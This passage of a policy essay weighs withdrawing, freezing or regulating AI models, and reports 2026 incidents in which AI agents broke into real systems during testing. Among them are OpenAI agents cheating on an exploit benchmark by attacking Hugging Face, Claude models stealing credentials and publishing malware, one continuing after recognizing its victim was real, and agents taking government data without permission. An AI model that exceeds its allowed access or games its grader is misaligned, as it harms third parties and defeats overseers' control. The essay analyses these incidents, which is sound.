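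AI companies joined in two months later, on 27 August, when more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, backed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (2026). They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months, and that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare. They asked governments to pay for defense at hospitals, water utilities and local authorities, and AI developers to supply those places with models, money and hands-on help. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, notes that the appeal followed breaches by AI models that had escaped their tests. Some of the signatories were therefore offering to sell protection against a danger their industry had helped create. That is a reason to check their claims, but hospitals would need the protection regardless of who sold it.

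It is uncertain whether defenders gain more than attackers. Suppose the hospital's software has 100 serious flaws, and a model can find 95 of them. If the hospital runs the model first and fixes all 95, an attacker whose model finds the same ones gets nothing. But if every search finds a different 95, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one of the remaining five, and one may be enough. An attacker can also use a flaw the day he finds it, while a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to repair it. The companies recommend other protections for such machines, like limiting what can connect to them.

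The history of software security is somewhat encouraging for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they could run the tools on their own systems with fuller access than any outsider. Defense may be harder in biology, since a software company can send out a repair overnight but nobody can do the same for human bodies. The best defenses there are mostly controls on materials and equipment.

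Some people accept the need for AI in defense but deny that AI is a normal technology. The essay *AI is not normal technology* opposes slowing Western defenses while adversaries improve their attacks, because AI is so unusual. That would be a good reason to build Marlin 2 if adversaries were going to get something equally strong. If a freeze bound them too, defenders might be better off than they are now. Attackers would have only today's models and whatever tools they built around them, and the hospital could keep using Marlin to find and fix its flaws. If adversaries ignored the freeze, the hospital would have to defend itself with Marlin against attackers who had something better.

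## How much danger comes from systems already in use

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened inside developers' own training and testing, so withdrawing every public product beforehand wouldn't have prevented them. But criminals and vulnerable people use models that are already on sale or free to download. The case for taking Marlin away from the hospital therefore depends more on misuse and harm to users than on the well-publicized break-ins.

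### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, from 9 to 13 July while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of their 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the damage known by 16 July. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. The damage could easily have been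 worse, but one of Hugging Face's investigators noticed that the agents had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

Both OpenAI models named so far were being tested. OpenAI (2026) says it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left off the filters that screen customers' requests, to measure the most they could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the unreleased prototype, not the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main driver of the intrusion. OpenAI could have shut down ChatGPT on 8 July and still run the test the next day.

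The incident does matter for public products, because they could learn the same behavior in training. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have encouraged some of it, since agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio's explanation that if the program that scores a model's work fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. If Halden trains its products and its prototypes with the same scoring program, the hospital's version of Marlin could learn to cheat too. Filters might block the worst results, but they wouldn't remove the tendency to cheat.

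OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In each test, Claude was told to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

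Three Claude models were responsible, and they behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three. In every run the model recognized that the company was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
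- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. That is plausible, since the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring. But they had their normal safety training, and Opus 4.7 still continued after recognizing that the victim was real, so a customer who uses it relies heavily on the filters. Anthropic also points out that the newest model behaved best, which would be a reason to keep developing, though it admits that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

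Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Halden's customers gave Marlin a million agent tasks a day, the same rate would mean about 43 break-ins daily. The real rate for ordinary work must be far lower, because Anthropic had told Claude to break into something. The Australian case is harder to set aside because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent took public and non-public data and lacked the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. OpenAI's *How we will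 do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologizes for it.

The incident did little direct harm, but the response was poor. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the message a day and a half later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

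The hospital might well give Marlin a similar task, such as comparing its spending with national figures. If the public version were as persistent and its filters missed the problem, the hospital could be responsible for a break-in. Forlini describes another research task in which an internal OpenAI model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Several times, the model produced text questioning whether this was ethical. The automated grader marked some of its answers correct anyway, which is the kind of reward Bengio warns about.

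OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company often learned of them only months later. Developers can reread their own test records, but a business that runs Marlin may keep none. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed Claude in their systems. So even if few break-ins by customers' agents are known, that is weak evidence that few have happened.

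To prevent the summer's incidents, a government would have had to regulate what developers did in their laboratories. It could have required them to seal off test environments, monitor every run and report break-ins within days. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such work. Destroying the models would have prevented the incidents more thoroughly by leaving nothing to test. A freeze that began early enough would have stopped developers from building the prototype, but they could still have run unsafe tests on the models they already had.

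### Biological weapons

Unlike a break-in at a laboratory, which needs only a careless developer, misuse requires someone who wants to do harm. The danger depends on how much a model adds to what that person could already do. The worst case is a novice who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks that together imitated the work of building a virus. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and 76 to rely on the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group, so the models made no significant difference.

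The AI group looked slightly better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate in four out of five. In cell culture, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a gap that could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6 times.

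Only nine people finished, so the trial could have ruled out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, from about 7 percent to 13, a trial of this size would still have missed the effect more than half the time. The participants were also novices with a few weeks to work. A trained biologist with a year might gain more from a model because she could act on its advice, or less because she already knew most of it.

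The trial's most important limit is probably the age of its models, which date from mid-2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the trial is good evidence that people overestimated the danger of the models they had at the time, but much weaker evidence about the ones on sale now.

The study by Hong and colleagues also shows how misleading a written test can be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a weapons planning exercise as people with only the internet. The study found no similar increase in laboratory work, where a novice also needs manual skill and has to notice when something has gone wrong.

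Developers have since become more worried. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. These judgments guide the company's precautions but don't measure how many more people could now make a weapon. Still, Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger, since the finding obliges it to put stricter safeguards on its product.

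Supporters of withdrawal can fairly ask why anyone should sell a product that might help a murderer make a known weapon. The usual answer is that developers can block dangerous biology while leaving nearly everything else available. Halden could refuse almost all questions about modifying viruses without making the hospital's discharge letters any worse. Some vaccine researchers would lose a useful assistant unless Halden checked who they were and gave them wider access.

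Filtering Marlin's outputs or withdrawing it would not protect anyone from open-weight models. A worldwide freeze could meaningfully reduce the danger from open-weight models by keeping more capable ones from appearing. A freeze now would come in time if Hong and colleagues' result still roughly holds for today's open-weight models. If those models already give a novice substantial help, controls on materials and laboratory equipment would matter more.

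### Cyberattacks

People are already misusing AI for cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that helps organizations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

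A familiar attack can do much more damage once it becomes cheap. Suppose a criminal spends $100 in labor on each attempt to hold a clinic's files for ransom, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, for an average ransom of $50,000. Each success costs him $100,000, so he doesn't bother. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to $10, each success costs $10,000 and he makes $40,000. Thousands more clinics are then worth attacking, even though the method hasn't improved.

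"A marked rise" gives no figure, and it is hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. An agency learns only of attacks that victims report or that it detects, and it may have started looking harder for AI after the summer's incidents. A person, an ordinary script or a model can also carry out the same break-in and leave similar traces.

Attackers' use of open models limits how much withdrawing closed models could reduce attacks. Suppose 60 percent of these attackers use open models and 40 percent use resold access to closed ones. If governments withdrew the closed models, the 60 percent would be unaffected. If three quarters of the others then switched to open models, attacks would fall by only 10 percent. Halden could achieve part of that reduction without withdrawing Marlin, by checking customers' identities and closing resold accounts.

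Rules on use can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. It first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, including Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. OpenAI has since put Hugging Face in a program that gives approved defenders wider access. The program is a sensible fix, but a small hospital would need approval before an attack and may not know the program exists.

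The centre's most useful finding is that ordinary precautions still work. If nearly all the attacks would have failed against a well-run network, a government can probably prevent more of them by paying for hospitals to update and back up their systems than by withdrawing Marlin.

### Harm to users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

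These numbers are uncertain because such conversations are rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the errors would add 800,000 people to a count. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the users' distress. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot.

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched doctors' notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by making delusions worse. The true number could be much higher, since a case was recorded only if a doctor learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down. It could also be lower, because someone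 who is becoming delusional may spend all night talking to a chatbot as a result of the illness. Without a similar group of patients who didn't use chatbots, the notes can't be used to determine whether chatbot use worsened the illness or resulted from it.

Surveys have the same difficulty. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 20,000 adults and found that daily AI users had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. They asked about use and symptoms at the same time, so the link may exist because depressed people turn to chatbots more.

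A randomized trial can deal with this problem, but only for the things the researchers randomize. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Those who chose to use it longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers hadn't randomized the time people spent, and no group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

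Some chatbots also appear to help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for therapy, and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression, considerably more than on the waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because almost any attention might have helped. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot have no such supervision.

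None of these studies could detect a small increase in suicides, even one that would mean many deaths across the whole population. Suppose a chatbot caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. The expected number of extra deaths would be less than 0.001 in a four-week trial of 981 people, but 8,000 a year among 800 million users. A benefit of the same size would be just as hard to detect, so nobody knows whether chatbots have caused more deaths than they have prevented.

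Individual cases can show what went wrong even when they can't establish how often it happens. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI. They allege that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations went on. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Whoever is right about the cause, both figures suggest that the software detected the danger but that this wasn't enough. Halden could end such a conversation, alert a parent or bring in a trained person, and a legislature could require it to.

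A rule like that is easier to defend than withdrawal because the present evidence shows that some vulnerable people come to harm, but not that the average user does. If companies can't make the rule work for teenagers, a legislature could bar teenagers from using chatbots without restricting the hospital's service. A freeze would not help these users and might delay a safer model.

### Which remedy fits which danger

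The table assumes that governments can enforce each remedy on developers within reach of the law, and it leaves out the remedies' costs. The last row covers what many supporters of a freeze fear most, which is losing control of future models.

| Danger | Would withdrawing public models reduce it? | Would a freeze on new models reduce it? | Would a rule on use reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during a developer's own tests | No; the developer keeps the weights and can go on testing | Partly; there would be no stronger models to test | Only if the rule also covers testing |
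| Break-ins by customers' agents | Yes, for closed models | No, except by keeping stronger agents off the market | Partly, by limiting what agents can connect to |
| Help with biological weapons | Partly; open-weight copies remain | Yes, by keeping stronger models from appearing | Partly, through filters on closed models |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | A little, by ending resold access to closed models | Not today's attacks, but it would limit later ones | A little, through identity checks; better security would do more |
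| Harm to vulnerable users | Yes, for closed models, though any help they give would end too | No | Yes, if companies can recognize these users and respond well |
| Loss of control over a more capable successor | Only by slowing work on the successor | Yes, for as long as the freeze holds | Very little |

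## What withdrawal would cost

If a government withdrew Marlin to protect the people it harms, everyone else would lose it as well. People who use it at home would lose something they value, and the hospital would need more staff to write the same letters. Halden's investors and lenders would lose money on underused data centers. Users would also lose any later benefits from learning to use Marlin better. These losses overlap, so adding them up would count some of them twice.

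### What users would lose

The price of a chatbot is a poor guide to its value because most people use a free version. Economists prefer to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They can measure it by asking how much money someone would accept to go without the product. If a subscriber would need at least $30 to give up Marlin for a month, she loses $30 of surplus in a month without it. That $30 is in addition to the $20 she would save on her subscription.

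Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put this kind of question to 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each person one sum, picked at random between $1 and $500, and asked whether he or she would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in exchange. Fewer people refuse as the sum rises, and the area under that falling curve gives the average value per user, $124.50 a month. For the whole country, that comes to

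$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year.

The same method had given $116 billion for July 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest figure, $183 billion for July 2026, or about half a percent of US GDP. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user had fallen slightly.

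Most users would lose far less than that average if generative AI were withdrawn, while a minority would lose much more. In March, half of users would have given up a month's access for about $11, and if everyone valued it at that, the total would be only $16 billion a year. About 12 percent refused even $500. They account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, even though the researchers capped their valuations at $500.

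Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when the money is real. They may also want more than twelve times the monthly amount to go without for a year. But each respondent considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student who would fall behind her classmates without Marlin might demand $100 to give it up, but only $20 if the whole class lost it too. For people in her position, the survey overstates what a general withdrawal would cost. If the government withdrew only Marlin, most users would lose much less, because they could switch to a rival.

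### What employers would lose

Trials of AI at work often find large gains on particular tasks. In customer support, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made staff 14 to 15 percent more productive on average and novices 34 percent more, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Withdrawing the assistant would lower average output by up to 13 percent and novices' output by 25 percent if staff had learned nothing from it, but they kept part of their gain when it went down.

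Scientists report gains of a similar size. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI, and the hours are the scientists' own estimates. The time saved doesn't turn directly into discoveries. The scientists reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent a lot of time checking AI's output. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory. A biologist who lost Marlin would spend longer on code and papers, but her experiments would take about as long as before.

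People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers believed that AI had sped them up, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent.

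METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten of the original programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate still included no effect. Becker and colleagues think the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably hurt recruitment too. The refusals are still a sign that a withdrawal would be unwelcome, but the programmers in the 2025 experiment would probably have missed AI too, even though it slowed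 them down.

A milder policy would withdraw only the newest models and leave people with older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 with others using the company's older Opus 4.6 on the task of making a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. On that task, withdrawing only the newer model would nearly double the time people needed. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the task was in AI research, where many supporters of withdrawal would welcome a slowdown.

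Programmers may also write more code without their companies finishing much more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed more than 700 companies and compared early adopters of AI with companies that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents led companies to write 30 percent more lines of code, but the companies didn't finish significantly more work, and the study ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12 percent. The extra code piled up with reviewers. If these companies lost their agents, they would write much less code but might finish nearly as much software.

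Earnings have hardly changed either. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, lawyers and programmers, to official records of their pay and hours. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently on average from similar workers who didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the average time saved at 3 percent. Pay is an imperfect measure of output, because an employer can keep the gain as profit or let staff do the job more thoroughly. The records also end before agents became common.

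*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has so far had only small effects on productivity and jobs across the US economy. But Alex Imas, who also worked on the survey of scientists, argued in March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the national figures were beginning to show a gain. If the tools were withdrawn now, employers would probably lose less than the trials suggest, but the loss is likely to grow each year as they reorganize their work around the tools.

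### What blocks and outages show

These studies mostly measure what happens when people get AI, but Italy provided evidence of what happens when they lose it. On 31 March 2023, its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why the ban was a good natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects one group and spares a similar one. The regulator acted over privacy rather than economic conditions and gave no warning, so researchers could compare Italians with other Europeans who still had the service.

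*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracked more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days without ChatGPT, then recovered. That large a drop was not very plausible, since ChatGPT was only four months old. The researchers later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week.

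According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of Bertomeu and colleagues' main result, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse than similar European shares during the block. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because if a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing an entire month's profit lowers its value by only 0.4 percent. Investors must have feared a much longer ban or further regulation, unless the estimate picked up something unrelated to ChatGPT.

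ChatGPT outages provide shorter tests of withdrawal. *Generative AI and the stock market*, from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes a study of eight outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Singapore Management University, where some of the researchers work, says share trading fell by roughly 10 percent. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a drop of about 6 percent among small investors. So people were already relying on ChatGPT for financial decisions, but a missed trade isn't lost output, and many investors could place the same order later.

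The cost of a short block can be a poor guide to the cost of a permanent one. Suppose Marlin saves the hospital's doctors 1,000 hours a month. If it fails for two hours, the letters are delayed and the hospital loses almost nothing. If it fails for a month, the doctors work expensive overtime. If it never comes back, the hospital hires six or seven people and pays them every year. Scaling up the cost of the two-hour outage would greatly underestimate the cost of permanent withdrawal, and scaling up the cost of the overtime could overestimate it.

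Evasion also reduced the measured losses in Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* documents a rise in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. Italians would have lost more under a strict ban. A permanent ban that was just as easy to evade would cause smaller losses than a strict one, but it would also protect fewer people. The block is also dated evidence because people and companies depend on these tools far more now than they did in early 2023. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more recent, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a full withdrawal because most customers could switch to another model.

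### What investors and lenders would lose

Halden's data centers would become what economists call a stranded investment, losing much of their value if nobody could legally run the models they serve. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He estimates that the boom in this spending has raised GDP by only 0.3 percent, because the country imports most of the equipment. His estimate rises to 0.6 percent when it includes the extra consumer spending encouraged by the stock market boom.

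Furman, an economist who used the Federal Reserve's model for these estimates, also modeled an end to the construction boom and the loss of the gains in AI shares. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. But he did not model a ban on the product. The forecasting firm Capital Economics also thinks a recession unlikely after a retreat in AI investment, but only if demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). A withdrawal would outlaw much of that demand.

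The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives more reason to worry about the debts. The Bank calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. According to Bank figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, and their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors merely lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Wachter and Wachter go further in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), saying that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits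 grow in line with their spending.

A sudden withdrawal wouldn't wipe out the whole $4 trillion. Several of these companies earn large profits from advertising, shopping or ordinary software, and they could use some of their data centers for other computing. But a lender to a company that only rents out AI chips might recover very little.

Most of the fall in share prices is not a separate cost. Halden's shares are valuable because investors expect customers to pay for Marlin in the future, and what customers pay is part of the value they get from it. A careful estimate counts the lost service once, then adds the damage from the upheaval, such as bankruptcies, forced sales and a recession. The money already spent on chips is gone whatever the government decides. A gradual phase-out would reduce the upheaval by giving lenders time to collect debts and hospitals time to hire, but it would leave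 the models in use for longer.

A freeze would hurt investors too, since they have paid for growth that would no longer happen. But Halden would still have Marlin's revenue to pay its debts.

### Benefits that would never arrive

People have yet to receive much of the benefit that existing models could bring. Suppose today's models would eventually raise output by 3 percent, but only a third of that gain has arrived because most employers are still learning to use them. Withdrawal would reduce output by 1 percent this year and by up to 3 percent later, even if nobody trained a better model.

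Economists disagree widely about how large AI's eventual benefit will be. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, assuming that it will do only a small share of the economy's tasks well. A presentation by Collis lists two more optimistic forecasts of added annual growth: half a percentage point from the economist Tyler Cowen and one and a half from Goldman Sachs. After ten years, those would add about 5 and 16 percent to output.

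These forecasts don't separate existing models from their successors, so they overstate the losses from withdrawal alone. Marlin 2's contribution would also be lost under a freeze, as would the cures in Bostrom's timing model, which depend on superintelligence. Withdrawal would additionally prevent the further spread of existing models, including their use by researchers looking for treatments.

### What people would get back

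Some of the gains from withdrawal could go to young workers. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent between 2022 and 2025. It also cites a study led by Morgan Frank, which found that hiring for such jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but the companies that had adopted chatbots weren't responsible for it. Extending Italy's block to every country might therefore restore fewer jobs than campaigners hope. It would still create some, like the six or seven at the hospital. Those wages would benefit the people hired, but the hospital would otherwise have spent the money on something else.

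Withdrawal would also free resources, and some of the builders, chips and loans that now go to Halden could go to houses and factories. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), reports that demand from AI companies has raised the price of memory chips and that the increase is reaching consumer electronics. The Bank of England suspects that the sector's borrowing is raising interest rates worldwide. According to Furman, US private investment outside data centers and computing equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP.

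Electricity would become cheaper too, mainly for people near large data centers. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. AI accounted for only part of that, though the share has grown since. Halden's costs already include the electricity it buys, so the only extra gain would come from avoiding what it doesn't pay for, such as pollution and its neighbors' higher bills.

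The financial system might also be safer in the long run. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout between 2025 and 2032. If governments will eventually withdraw these models, doing so early would strand much less money. That is a good argument against waiting, but only for someone who already expects a withdrawal. A freeze would also stop much of the new spending, without removing the revenue that supports earlier investments.

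### How much safety would justify the cost

Suppose that, after subtracting these gains, withdrawal costs 1 percent of world output a year, or about $1.2 trillion. This is a round number for the sake of the example. American users' surplus alone comes to half a percent of GDP, and employers' losses would add to it, but many countries use AI less. By the same rule as for any other precaution, withdrawal is worth it if the cut in the yearly chance of a catastrophe (Δp), times the loss, exceeds the yearly cost. Here the loss is the number of people killed times the value of saving one life. American regulators use a value of more than $10 million for one life. A lower figure, $1 million, allows for lower incomes elsewhere. For a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, the break-even point is

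Δp = $1.2 trillion ÷ (8 billion × $1 million) = 0.00015,

or 0.015 percentage points. Withdrawal would have to remove about one chance in 6,700 of extinction each year. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| People killed | Value per life | Yearly cost of withdrawal | Break-even cut in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $1 million | 1% of world output | 0.015 percentage points |
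| 8 billion | $10 million | 1% | 0.0015 points |
| 8 billion | $1 million | 3% | 0.045 points |
| 100 billion, including future generations | $1 million | 1% | 0.0012 points |
| 100 million | $1 million | 1% | 1.2 points |
| 10 million | $1 million | 1% | 12 points |
| 10 million | $10 million | 1% | 1.2 points |

The case for withdrawal depends most on how many people a disaster would kill. If each disaster would kill 10 million people, withdrawal would have to prevent roughly one every eight years to be justified, even if no other measure could prevent them. If the disaster would be human extinction, a tiny reduction in its probability would be enough.

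But only the reduction in risk beyond what a freeze achieves counts in favor of withdrawal. Suppose a freeze would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent a year to 0.2 percent, and withdrawing existing models as well would cut it to 0.19 percent. Withdrawal would then reduce the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points. That is less than the 0.015 needed to justify withdrawal if a life is valued at $1 million, but well above what is needed at $10 million. The cost of withdrawal should also include only what it adds to the cost of a freeze, so it should exclude the lost benefits of Marlin 2, which the freeze would already have given up.

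Withdrawal could affect risk more by changing the chance that the freeze holds. In this example, a freeze that holds removes 0.8 points of risk a year. If shutting down Halden's business left the company with less money and fewer chips to break the freeze, and so raised the chance of it holding from 80 to 90 percent, that would remove another 0.08 points a year, more than five times the break-even amount. If users were so angry at losing their chatbots that the chance fell to 70 percent, withdrawal would instead add 0.08 points a year.

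Withdrawal can also cause deaths. If a life is valued at $1 million, 1.2 million deaths a year are equivalent to $1.2 trillion, so the break-even point would double if slower research or worse medical care killed that many people. A financial crisis would raise the annual cost most if the withdrawal were brief. A recession that cost 3 percent of one year's output would add an average of 0.3 percent of output a year to the cost of a ten-year withdrawal, but it would quadruple the cost of a one-year withdrawal.

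Nobody can measure a change of 0.015 points in the yearly risk of extinction, so a government that chose or rejected withdrawal would be relying on judgment about whether existing models make a catastrophe more likely.

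## Whether deployed models can be withdrawn

A government that judged a closed model too dangerous could order its developer to end the service, and the US government showed in June 2026 that this can work quickly. Destroying the weights is harder, and recalling every copy of an open-weight model is probably impossible.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

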